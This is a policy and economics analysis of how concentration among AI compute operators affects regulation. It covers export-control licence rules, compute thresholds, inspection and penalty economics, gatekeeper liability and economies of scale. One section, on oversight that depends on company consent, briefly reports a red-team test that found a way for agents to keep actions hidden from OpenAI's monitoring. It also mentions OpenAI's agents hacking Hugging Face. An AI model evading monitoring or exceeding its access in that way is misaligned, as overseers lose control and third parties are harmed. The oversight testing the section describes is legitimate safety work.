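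The proposal also left out American customers. Under the order, a domestic lab had to report its own large training runs, but its cloud provider did not have to confirm the report. The order was revoked in January 2025. Two months later, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed but not enacted.

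The US government has since used export controls to address foreign customers again. Guidance in 2025 treated a customer's plan to train models for Chinese companies as a warning sign for exporters, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in charge of export controls, issued a binding rule on remote access. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

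According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone exporting or transferring the chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed that accounts for the number of bits per operation. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count together. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

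This rule's threshold is less than a hundredth of the old order's cluster threshold, so it can reach fairly small neoclouds. Operators must find out who ultimately owns their customers, much as they would have under the abandoned proposal. But the rule does not depend on there being few operators, because the government's authority comes from the chips, which remain subject to American export law wherever they are. The government would not have this authority over a data centre whose chips were designed and made without American technology.

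### Model level: thresholds for developers

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must report serious incidents and assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks that could affect society widely. As passed in 2025, California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. Under both laws, the developer estimates its training compute and supplies the documents, and the authority has to read them and decide what to do.

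These duties fall on the developers of large models, whoever owns the chips. Anthropic has to comply for any model above the threshold, even though it rents nearly all its compute. A cloud company with a million chips has no such duty if it trains no large models. If the five frontier labs rented all their compute from 500 small data-centre companies, the authorities would still have only the five labs to deal with. They would have to deal with 500 developers if that many built large models, even if all of them rented from one company that owned all the world's chips.

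The number of developers above a fixed threshold can grow quickly even if chip ownership stays concentrated. At 34% utilisation, reaching the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days takes about 3,800 H100s, less than half a percent of CoreWeave's fleet. Many companies that could never build a frontier data centre could rent that many chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that there were between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of that threshold, in mid-2025.

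A regulator can limit the number of developers it oversees by raising the threshold. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it regularly. But the compute used for frontier training has been doubling about every six months, so a tenfold increase would cover only about 20 months of growth. After that, the regulator would have to raise the threshold again or oversee more developers.

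Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical way to verify them. A cloud provider could check a developer's figure against the developer's compute budget. Officials can therefore examine each developer closely only if the threshold covers few of them, and can catch a false report only if someone other than the developer holds records.

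### Operators that are their own customers

When a frontier lab uses machines operated by its own corporate group, no outside cloud provider can monitor its use or cut it off. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI used about 3.2 million of the five frontier labs' 6.1 million H100-equivalents, mostly on machines that their own corporate groups operated. Google can record which of its chips DeepMind uses, but a regulator relying on those records would be trusting Google to report on itself. Google is also unlikely to cut off its own lab for breaking a rule.

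Heim and colleagues would hold such companies to the same duties as other providers, but they accept that a company has strong reasons to report falsely on itself. Close partnerships create a milder version of the problem, since Amazon profits when Anthropic grows, as Microsoft does with OpenAI. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024.

They propose more outside scrutiny, through direct inspections and whistleblower schemes. For the longer term, they suggest rules like those that keep banks sound, possibly enforced through operating licences or access to advanced chips. Financial regulators already supervise corporations that run their own banks. Governments could also use antitrust law to limit the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude.

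This is a workable answer, but it removes much of the appeal of cloud-level governance, which was that private companies would do most of the checking. The government has to do it instead, using facility-level tools. Having few operators helps a great deal here, because a government could keep permanent inspectors at three companies, though it would still have to cover many sites.

Having fewer operators is not always an advantage. The largest companies are the most able to build both AI models and data centres, and a market with only such companies would have no independent providers. SpaceX used Colossus 1 internally before renting it to Anthropic, a competitor, and it has less reason to cover up for Anthropic than for its own lab. Anthropic's plan to lease data centres of its own could have the opposite effect, because the companies managing the sites might not know what the chips were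 running.

### The concentration each lever needs

Of the levers in the table, only the November 2026 licence rule is tied by law to particular chips. Several others depend on officials being able to rate a machine's speed in operations per second.

| Lever | Whose concentration it needs | Whether it needs a particular chip |
|---|---|---|
| Register of very large clusters | Nobody's for filing; few large sites for checking | No, but it needs a rated speed |
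| Register above 16 H100-equivalents (Scher and colleagues) | Chip makers and sellers, whose records help to find small clusters | No, but it needs a rated speed and traceable sales |
| Satellite and power monitoring | Sites, whoever operates them | No, but the chips must use a lot of power |
| On-site inspection | Sites, whoever operates them | No |
| Provider records and customer identification | Nobody's, though thorough checks need few large customers | No |
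| Recognising training runs from usage data | Large customers | No, but the provider must adjust its methods to the hardware |
| Proof of a job's code or data | Nobody's | Yes, one with a suitable protected area |
| Catching split runs and refusing service | Providers with enough capacity for a large run | No |
| Licence rule of November 2026 | Chip suppliers within reach of American law | Yes, chips that the export rules cover |
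| Training-compute thresholds | Developers of large models | No, but the machine must compute in countable operations |

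## Why a few large operators are easier to regulate than many small ones

Most levers cost somebody money to obey, so they work only to the extent that firms comply. The economist Gary Becker proposed the standard way of analysing compliance in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), where he treated offenders as people who weigh the gain from an offence against the punishment they expect. On this model, a firm that cares only about profit complies if

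probability of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

A larger number of operators can lower both the chance that inspectors will catch a violation and the fine a regulator can collect. Inspectors have less time for each operator, and each operator is likely to be smaller and less able to pay a large fine.

### Fifty inspections a year

Suppose an agency can make 50 inspections a year, and each one finds any violation at the company inspected. With ten operators, it can inspect each one five times, so it is certain to catch a violation, and a fine slightly larger than the gain from the violation is enough to deter it. With 1,000 operators, each has a 5% chance of being inspected, so the fine must be more than 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 times the gain. To deter a violation worth $10 million, the agency would have to threaten a fine of over $200 million.

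Repeated visits also make up for poor inspections. If each visit had only an even chance of finding a violation, five independent visits would have a 97% chance. With 1,000 operators, each would face a 2.5% chance of detection, so the fine would have to be more than 40 times the gain to deter a violation.

An agency with enough inspectors for 50 inspections could hire more, but visiting 1,000 operators five times each would take a hundred times as many inspections. It could instead concentrate on the seven largest owners, which hold 78% of the world's AI compute. Visiting each of them seven times would leave one inspection for all the other owners. Those smaller owners might also move or hide, as many Bitcoin miners did after China banned mining in 2021.

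In this section, "inspection" means examining a company's accounts, logs and internal controls. It excludes on-site inspections because their workload depends on the number of sites rather than the number of companies.

### The chance that one operator breaks the rule

If each of N operators has a probability q of breaking a rule in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

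1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If each operator independently has a 2% chance of breaking a rule, the chance that at least one breaks it is about 10% with five operators and almost 100% with 500. The average share of operators that break the rule is 2% in both cases, so the difference matters mainly for rules that a single violation can defeat, such as a ban on a dangerous training run.

Operators probably don't decide independently, because they watch their rivals, take similar legal advice and face the same courts. Suppose that in one year out of a hundred a common cause, such as a rival country's breakthrough, leads all of them to break the rule, and that in other years each breaks it independently with a probability of about 1%. Each operator's overall risk is still 2% a year.

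| Operators | Independent decisions | With a common cause one year in a hundred | All always act alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 5.9% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 40% | 2% |
| 500 | 99.996% | 99.4% | 2% |

When violations share a common cause, a year without any is more likely, but the chance that all five operators break the rule together also rises, from about three in a billion to about 1%. Five firms in a close race might be especially prone to breaking it together, since each would quickly notice if another stopped complying.

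The 2% is only an illustration, and q may depend on the operator's size. A large company has more to lose from a scandal, but it may also have more to gain from being first with a new model.

A regulator enforcing a ban should count only the operators able to do what the ban forbids. Dividing the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 equally among 500 operators would give each 40,000, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three months. Dividing them among 500,000 operators would give each only 40, and the same run would take over two centuries. Spreading compute among more operators therefore makes a ban harder to enforce only until each has too little to break it, unless small operators can pool their machines.

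### Firms that cannot pay the penalty

A fine of 20 times the gain deters only a firm that could pay it. A party that cannot pay everything it owes is called judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who faces a liability of $100,000. That person will treat it the same as a liability of $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

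In the inspection example, a firm with a 5% chance of being caught can expect to lose at most 5% of its assets, so no fine will deter it from a violation worth more than that. A firm with $100 million in assets would go ahead with a violation worth $6 million. If inspectors were certain to catch it, a fine could deter it from any violation worth less than $100 million.

Shavell's own model concerns accidents. Suppose a security upgrade costs $10 million and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 5% to 2%. The upgrade is worthwhile because it prevents $30 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for any accident it causes, an operator with $1 billion in assets would buy it. An operator with $200 million in assets would not, because its expected payments would fall by only 3% × $200 million = $6 million. The upgrade pays for itself only if a firm has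 at least about $330 million in assets.

A negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it took too little care, works better here. The upgrade would then free the firm from all liability and save it 5% of its assets instead of 3%, so any firm with more than $200 million would buy it. Shavell shows that negligence rules have this advantage in general, but that neither rule works on firms with very few assets.

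Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* distinguishes between offenders who escape detection and offenders who cannot pay, which earlier writers had often treated as one problem. When a firm breaks a rule deliberately, more inspectors would help with both problems, because a higher chance of detection reduces the fine needed to deter it. More inspectors would help less with accidents that are too obvious to miss, because the firm's assets still limit how much it can pay.

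One remedy Shavell considers is to require a minimum level of assets, but this also shuts out firms that could have covered the expected harm but not the worst case. Applied to compute, the requirement would leave only large operators, so the government would create the concentration that made its job easier. Another remedy, compulsory insurance, would let small operators stay in business. It works well if insurers can see how careful each firm is and set premiums accordingly. If they can't, full insurance removes the firm's reason to take care.

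Large firms can also be judgment-proof, meaning that they can't pay for all the harm they cause. Shavell mentions an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Some of the harms people fear from AI would exceed Google's assets, and a fine after the event would come too late. For those risks, the authority has to set safety rules in advance and check that firms follow them, so it still needs enough inspectors.

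### Gatekeepers and intermediaries

Another of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to someone with money who can control the offender. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) studies a version in which the law penalises private parties who could have disrupted misconduct by refusing to cooperate. Accountants and lawyers can be liable in this way for their clients' frauds. A cloud provider is in a similar position, because a developer without its own chips must rent them to train a large model.

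Political scientists use the term "regulatory intermediaries" for private bodies that carry out part of a regulator's work, whether or not they are liable for failures. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal developed the idea in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (2017), and Heim and colleagues apply it to compute. One of their examples is airlines, which have to verify passengers' identities and refuse to let some of them board. They expect cloud providers to reduce a regulator's work because each provider typically serves several AI companies and can identify the customers whose compute use is large enough to matter. The first advantage depends on concentration, because if every developer had its own provider, the regulator would have as many providers to supervise as developers.

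Gatekeepers have weaknesses even when there are few of them. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, notes that they may work harder to avoid liability than to prevent wrongdoing, and that they depend financially on the clients they are supposed to watch. CoreWeave, for example, would risk about a fifth of its revenue by refusing service to OpenAI, so its reliance on a few large customers makes it a worse gatekeeper.

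*Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) reviews the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen's argument that a company will monitor its staff too little if what it finds can be used against it. A cloud provider could have the same reason not to install software that recognises training runs. One answer is to penalise providers for failing to monitor properly, instead of for every violation by a customer.

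Tuch discusses another proposal, by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, to require gatekeepers to report suspicions to a regulator in exchange for immunity. Tuch supports it but doubts that lawmakers can easily set the right amount of immunity. Broad immunity gives a gatekeeper little reason to keep investigating after filing a report, while narrow immunity makes the reporting duty just another burden.

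Giving large companies the role of enforcing rules also gives them power over others. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, finds that enforcement by private firms can help understaffed regulators, but warns that a badly designed system would create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". The danger is greater in AI than in most industries, because Google and Microsoft would be policing developers that compete with their own labs.

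### A parallel in carbon taxation

Carbon taxation shows how much work regulators can save by acting at a few points of control. *The Design of a Carbon Tax* (Metcalf and Weisbach, 2009) estimated that a US tax could cover about 80% of greenhouse gas emissions by collecting from fewer than 3,000 taxpayers. The tax would apply to fossil fuels upstream, at points such as coal mines and oil refineries, instead of to the millions of drivers and households who burn the fuel. With modest extra effort, it could cover nearly 90%.

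Ownership of AI compute is highly concentrated, so a tax on chips or a register of large clusters could cover most compute with very little administration.

The parallel is weaker for rules about what people do with compute. A tonne of coal releases much the same amount of carbon whoever burns it, so the tax office only needs to know how much coal the mine sold. An H100 can train a dangerous model or recommend videos, so a regulator also needs to know how it is used. A carbon tax that covers 80% of emissions still reduces them, but a ban on certain training runs that covers 80% of compute leaves out the smaller owners' 4.35 million H100-equivalents, many times what the largest known run needed.

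### How large firms can influence their regulator

A few firms can also organise more easily than many. Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups lobby more readily because each member receives a large share of the benefit. Suppose a rule costs an industry $1 billion a year, and a $50 million campaign would defeat it. If the industry consisted of five equal firms, each would save $200 million a year, so any one of them could profitably pay for the campaign alone. With 1,000 equal firms, each would save only $1 million a year and would rather let the others pay.

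Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out new competitors. Economists call the result regulatory capture. If Stigler is right, the industries that are easiest to inspect may also be the most likely to write their own rules.

This dispute came up in November 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined a law for frontier developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the labs, and limits on the speed of AI development. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he suggests that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government be able to block training or releases.

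David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that big labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, whereas companies making many small custom models cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of sales at a lab with $20 billion in revenue and half of sales at a start-up with $40 million.

The strength of Sacks's objection depends mainly on whom the law covers. Heim and colleagues expected their proposals to have little effect on competition, because the duties would apply only to providers of large-scale AI infrastructure and to customers whose workloads cost at least tens of millions of dollars. A similar threshold would exempt most of the companies Sacks has in mind. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download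 and modify. Extending the law to those models would make Sacks's objection much stronger, and could help keep the industry concentrated, since high fixed costs discourage new entrants.

Events in Washington that autumn don't fully support either side's account. Amodei first called for slower development in September, with support from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX. Eleven weeks later, the main result was a voluntary accord under which the labs would police themselves. Some of the largest firms had asked for binding rules and not obtained them, which counts against the simplest version of the capture theory. A sceptic could reply that self-policing without penalties suits the firms better than any law would.

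### Oversight that depends on the company's consent

Large firms usually know far more about their own systems than the regulator does. Tests by outsiders in 2026 show that determined investigators can narrow this gap, at least with the company's help. Those investigators examined developers, but a regulator examining a large cloud company would face much the same problem.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test of the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents for misbehaviour. One tester came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the other from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had access to OpenAI's internal code and documents and the monitors' instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring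 system* (2026) reports that the flaws they found included a way for agents to keep hundreds of recent actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not checked this.

Testing a lab with two people for three weeks takes six person-weeks. Testing five labs this thoroughly would take 30 person-weeks, and testing 500 would take 3,000, or about 60 years of one person's time. This is a strong practical argument for having few firms to oversee, particularly since few people have the skills to do the testing.

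But the testers depended on access that only OpenAI could give them. The same was true of the investigation after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was originally planned to involve two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice to address gaps in their data, for a total of six days. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had tested part of Anthropic's monitoring with "substantial access" from Anthropic. These companies cooperated, and the investigators learned things that the public would not otherwise know, but a company with something serious to hide could have refused.

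Amodei's embedded evaluators would have much longer to learn how a lab works. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticised the September version of the idea, under which companies would voluntarily commit to admitting evaluators. He pointed out that supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it. He also expected evaluators, on much lower salaries, to end up applying for jobs at the labs, where he had seen entry-level positions advertised at around $400,000. The November proposal addresses the first objection by making evaluators a legal requirement. The labs' salaries would still attract evaluators, though, and with only a few frontier labs, their most obvious future employers are the companies they examine.

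Under an earlier Anthropic framework described by The Decoder, developers would have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop developers from picking the most lenient one. Public funding for the evaluators would make them even less dependent on developers.

### Penalties and failures at the largest firms

A small firm can't pay a penalty larger than its assets, whereas the limit on a large firm's penalty is more often legal or political. California's SB 53, as passed, allows fines of at most $1 million per violation. Even if the state caught every violation, a fine of that size would deter a frontier lab only from violations worth less than $1 million to it. The EU AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a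 company with annual sales of $400 billion, the maximum would be $12 billion.

Cutting off a large operator would hurt it more than most fines, but it would harm thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong. A government would hesitate to do this to Amazon or Google, and their managers know it, but the government could shut down a small neocloud with little disruption. Breaking up the cloud market or opening it to more competitors would make such threats more credible, but it would give inspectors more companies to inspect.

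Concentration also increases the damage from a single failure. Suppose five equal operators run all the world's AI compute, and each has an independent 2% chance per year of a serious security breach. Each year there is then about a 10% chance that at least a fifth of that compute is affected. With 500 equal operators, 100 would have to be breached in the same year to affect a fifth of the compute, which is practically impossible if breaches are independent. But there would be about ten breaches a year instead of about one every ten years, and a thief would need only one to steal a particular model.

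Real operators differ from this example in two ways. Large companies can afford better security, so their risk per firm may be lower. Small operators often use the same chips and software, so one flaw could affect hundreds of them at once. Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the risks of compute governance, and recommend excluding small-scale computing from it. That would keep the number of regulated firms manageable without forcing small ones to close, as long as nothing they could do with their machines was dangerous enough to need a ban.

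## Economies of scale that do not depend on the chip

If some other machine replaced GPUs, operators would stay few only if the causes that keep them few today had little to do with GPUs. Most of those causes are economies of scale, meaning that a firm's cost per unit falls as it produces more. A firm that has a fixed cost F, which it pays however much it sells, and a variable cost c for each unit can produce q units at an average cost of

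F/q + c

The smallest output at which a firm gets close to the lowest possible average cost is its minimum efficient scale. As a rough rule,

number of firms a market can hold = size of the market ÷ minimum efficient scale

Labs and operators have different fixed costs. Since a lab can rent all its chips, large economies of scale in developing models don't explain why there are so few operators.

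### The cost of developing a frontier model

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development and nearly $6 billion on sales, marketing and other costs. These figures come from audited accounts described in *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. As a rough illustration, suppose that the research budget is a fixed cost, that the remaining $9 billion or so went on running models for customers, and that OpenAI has a billion users. Leaving out sales and marketing, the average cost is then $19 + $9 = $28 per user per year. A rival with the same research budget and half as many users would have an average cost of $47, and one with 100 million users would have an average cost of $199.

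A firm with these costs would need 10F/c users, or about 21 billion, to bring its average cost per user within 10% of c. That is more than twice the number of people alive. On cost alone, this market is a natural monopoly, meaning one firm can serve it more cheaply than two.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly. They pointed to the high fixed cost of training, which was an estimated $100 million or more for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. One model can also both plan holidays and check computer code, so a firm doesn't have to pay for a separate model for each use. Frontier labs need scarce chips and researchers, and they increasingly keep their methods secret. Behind the frontier, older chips and more plentiful engineers allow strong competition. Vipra and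 Korinek added that the market might be large enough to hold several leading firms anyway.

Several firms have stayed at the frontier. *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025), the revised version of the paper, describes "fierce competition among the leading players" but says economies of scale may still concentrate the market later. The largest lab has not pulled away from its rivals. Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, yet its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and by June investors valued it more highly than OpenAI. Exclusive ties between labs and cloud companies have also loosened. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider in 2023, but OpenAI has since signed contracts with Google and Amazon.

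However, the market may not be able to support as many labs as it has today. *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, an online summary of the revised paper, mentions an entrant that reached the top in 17 months, but also prices like those in Bertrand competition, where rivals undercut each other until the price barely covers the variable cost and leaves nothing to pay for F. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, or $13 per user in the illustration above, which covers c but not F. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company will probably burn another $40 billion in 2027. If investors stopped covering such losses, some labs might have to merge or give up frontier work.

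Growth in demand might not make room for more labs, because labs choose how much to spend on research. The economist John Sutton showed in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that when firms compete by spending on quality, a larger market can lead to larger budgets instead of more firms. For example, if customers pay labs $200 billion a year, half of that is left for research after running costs, and each lab must spend $20 billion on research, the market can support five labs. If revenue and research budgets both double, it can still support only five.

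Replacing GPUs probably wouldn't do much to change this. Cheaper hardware lowers the cost of a given training run, but labs have so far used the savings to train larger models. Epoch AI finds that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, yet OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple what it spent in 2025. F would fall only if better hardware arrived when more compute no longer improved models enough to be worth buying.

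In *AI and the Economy*, Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) describes an opposing "democratization effect", in which cheap access to AI tools lets small firms compete with large ones. But most of these firms rent a finished model, so they increase the number of users but not the number of frontier labs or large operators.

### Sites, power and networks

Operators have their own economies of scale, some of which come from the size of a single site. A planning application takes about as much work for 500 megawatts as for 50, and a high-voltage line with ten times the capacity costs far less than ten times as much. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West) quotes an annual report in which Microsoft told investors that its data centers depended on land it could build on, predictable energy, networking supplies and servers. If Microsoft stopped using GPUs, it would need different servers but would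 still depend on the other three.

Hardware that needed much less power could weaken this advantage, since a small connection would then support a large amount of compute. Recent efficiency gains have not had that effect. OpenAI's data-center power tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its compute grew about fourfold a year, so the gains gave it more compute without reducing its need for large sites.

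Even if large sites are cheaper, each could have a different owner. The campuses in Abilene and Indiana each hold only about 2.5% of the world's AI compute. If every operator had one site of that size, there would be room for about 40 operators. Big sites make it harder to enter the market, because an entrant has to raise billions of dollars and wait for a grid connection, but they don't explain why Google owns a quarter of the world's AI compute.

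Fast networks also require large installations, because a large cluster can finish a frontier training run in months instead of years. Networking costs more per chip as a cluster grows. In a common tree-shaped design built from 64-port switches, two layers of switches can connect 2,048 chips at full speed. Adding a third layer allows 65,536 chips but takes five-thirds as many switches per chip. Labs accept the higher cost to shorten training, so the network sets a minimum size for a useful installation without making the largest ones cheaper.

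This requirement comes mainly from the training method, in which chips constantly exchange results. Any hardware that had to divide a model among thousands of devices would still face it, but much faster devices, or methods that needed less communication, would reduce it. Bitcoin miners can work almost independently of each other, which is one reason economies of scale are more limited in mining.

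### Pooling uneven demand

An operator with many customers needs less spare capacity because they rarely all want the most at once. Let each of n customers use μ units of compute on average, with a standard deviation of σ, a measure of how much their use varies. If their demands are independent, their average total is nμ, but the standard deviation of the total is only σ√n. To meet demand nearly all the time, the operator needs a capacity of

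nμ + zσ√n

where z sets the safety margin. With z = 2, capacity is sufficient about 98% of the time if total demand follows a bell curve. If μ = 100 and σ = 40, a single customer needs 100 + 80 = 180 units, or 80% headroom above average demand. A hundred customers need 10,000 + 800 = 10,800 units, or 8% headroom.

The advantage of pooling levels off quickly, as the table shows. It is also smaller when customers' demands rise and fall together, for example because their users are awake at the same hours. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.25 between any two customers' demands.

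| Customers | Headroom if demands are independent | Headroom if demands are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 25% | 46% |
| 100 | 8% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 40% |

Pooling a hundred independent customers lowers the capacity needed per customer from 180 units to 108. Pooling ten thousand lowers it only to about 101. Pooling therefore gives a medium-sized cloud company a large advantage over a firm that runs its own machines, but gives Amazon only a small one over the medium-sized company.

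The number of customers is also a poor guide to how much headroom a provider needs when a few customers dominate. CoreWeave gets 45% of its revenue from Microsoft and 20% from OpenAI. If customers' use varied in proportion to what they paid, and many small customers made up the rest, CoreWeave would need about 39% headroom, as much as if it had only four equal customers. Long contracts can make customers pay for chips whether or not they use them, which shifts the cost of idle machines to the customers. Google can also limit that cost by filling quiet hours with its own work, such as training runs that can wait.

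Pooling works with any hardware that an operator can quickly reassign from one customer to another. A change of hardware could favour large operators for a time. If an operator's 100 customers needed four incompatible kinds of machine, it would have four pools of 25 customers, and its headroom would rise from 8% to 16%. The same split would raise the headroom of an operator with 10,000 customers only from 0.8% to 1.6%.

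### Bulk purchasing, cheap capital and scarce engineers

Hyperscalers already pay less for Nvidia's chips than neoclouds do. Large buyers could probably negotiate similar discounts on any chip, especially from a new chipmaker that needed a big first order.

Cheap capital could matter more. A company that borrows an amount P at an interest rate r and repays it in equal payments over T years pays

P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ᵀ)

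each year. For $10 billion of equipment that lasts five years, this is $2.31 billion at 5% interest and $2.77 billion at 12%, or 20% more. For a $10 billion building over 30 years, the payments are $0.65 billion and $1.24 billion, so the company with more expensive credit pays nearly twice as much. The rates are only illustrative, but the example shows that longer-lasting hardware would make cheap capital a greater advantage.

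New hardware would also be harder to borrow against. In 2023 CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips, an arrangement that Vipra and Myers West call unconventional. Lenders can accept chips as collateral more readily if many other companies would buy them after a default. An unfamiliar machine with few potential buyers would protect them less. A firm like Google would have less need for such loans because it can buy equipment with its own money or borrow against its whole business.

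Skilled staff are partly a fixed cost. Vipra and Myers West note that getting the most out of scarce hardware takes very specialised knowledge, much of it learned on the job and hard to write down. A team that costs $100 million a year and raises a fleet's output by 10% pays for itself only if the fleet costs more than $1 billion a year. An entrant may also have to offer higher pay, because the people it needs already work for the leading companies.

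Of these advantages, existing skill depends most on the chip. Engineers who know how to keep 100,000 GPUs running would have to relearn part of their work for chips that compute with light, and large operators would lose some of their lead. New operators can also learn quickly. According to Epoch AI, CoreWeave needed about three months to get delivered hardware into paid use in May 2025, but only weeks by late 2025. Knowledge of power, cooling and construction would still be useful for any hardware that needed large data centers.

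### What the largest firms are spending

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). These plans total up to $740 billion. *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) reported a similar total of $745 billion in July. An entrant would need to spend about $11 billion a year to match a twentieth of Amazon's budget.

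By October 2026 the five hyperscalers had also committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alphabet accounted for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times its figure a year earlier, and Meta for over $800 billion. The total includes $1.3 trillion of leases that have yet to start and $1.9 trillion of other orders. This total is only a rough guide to spending on compute, since the companies report commitments differently and include items such as Meta's consumer hardware and content deals at Alphabet and Amazon.

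Some of the leases last 30 years, far longer than companies normally keep AI chips. If a new kind of machine replaced GPUs in 2036, a company that began such a lease in 2027 would still have 21 years left on it. The lease would give the company a head start if the new machines needed similar buildings and as much power, but otherwise the rent would be a burden that new competitors did not have.

Labs are making commitments on a similar scale. In a July 2026 presentation, OpenAI projected spending about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. That averages $171 billion a year, compared with the roughly $36 billion in revenue it expected in 2026. In February it had given investors a figure of about $600 billion, although that may not have covered the same items. Partners are financing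 much of the construction, so OpenAI's budget adds data centers that OpenAI may not own or operate.

Even the largest companies are reaching the limits of their own cash. Stanciuc reports that Alphabet and Meta are spending more than their businesses bring in, and that Oracle, which began doing so earlier, does not expect to stop until 2028. These companies now depend more on savings or outside investors, which could narrow their advantage in capital over smaller firms.

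### Room for smaller operators

CoreWeave's growth shows that a company can become a large operator without being a hyperscaler. If its 0.85 million H100-equivalents were the minimum efficient scale, the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 would have been enough for about 23 operators. But ownership was about as concentrated as in a market of seven or eight equal firms. The costs of running compute may therefore explain only part of the concentration. Another likely cause is that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta already had large, profitable businesses that could pay for the chips and use them.

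CoreWeave's size is only a guess at the minimum efficient scale, though. The economist George Stigler proposed in *The Economies of Scale* (1958) that a size is probably efficient if firms of that size are gaining market share. By this test, the hyperscalers' rising share of AI compute up to the end of 2025 suggests that the largest firms had an advantage. But Nvidia's other customers took a growing share of its sales for most of 2026, which suggests that smaller firms could compete too, at least while demand was strong.

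Demand was strong for most of the year. Epoch AI estimates that the hourly price of GPU time rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Amazon could not meet all the demand for its cloud services even after raising its capital budget to $220 billion, according to IT之家's *数据中心四巨头未来数年将投入2.4万亿美元，豪赌AI基础设施* (2026). Customers who couldn't get chips from Amazon had good reason to try a neocloud. If the world's stock of AI compute triples in a year, as it did in 2025, and the minimum efficient scale stays the same, the market has room for 70 operators of CoreWeave's size instead of 23. But labs now want to rent several gigawatts at a time, so the scale an operator needs to win their business may be growing too.

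Neoclouds also had help from Nvidia. Vipra and Korinek reported in 2023 that Nvidia was giving CoreWeave preferential access to its chips to make the cloud market more competitive. Nvidia benefits from having many customers, especially when its largest ones design their own chips. If those chips replaced GPUs and their owners did not sell them, neoclouds would have no chips to buy, and fewer operators would remain even though the economies of scale had not changed.

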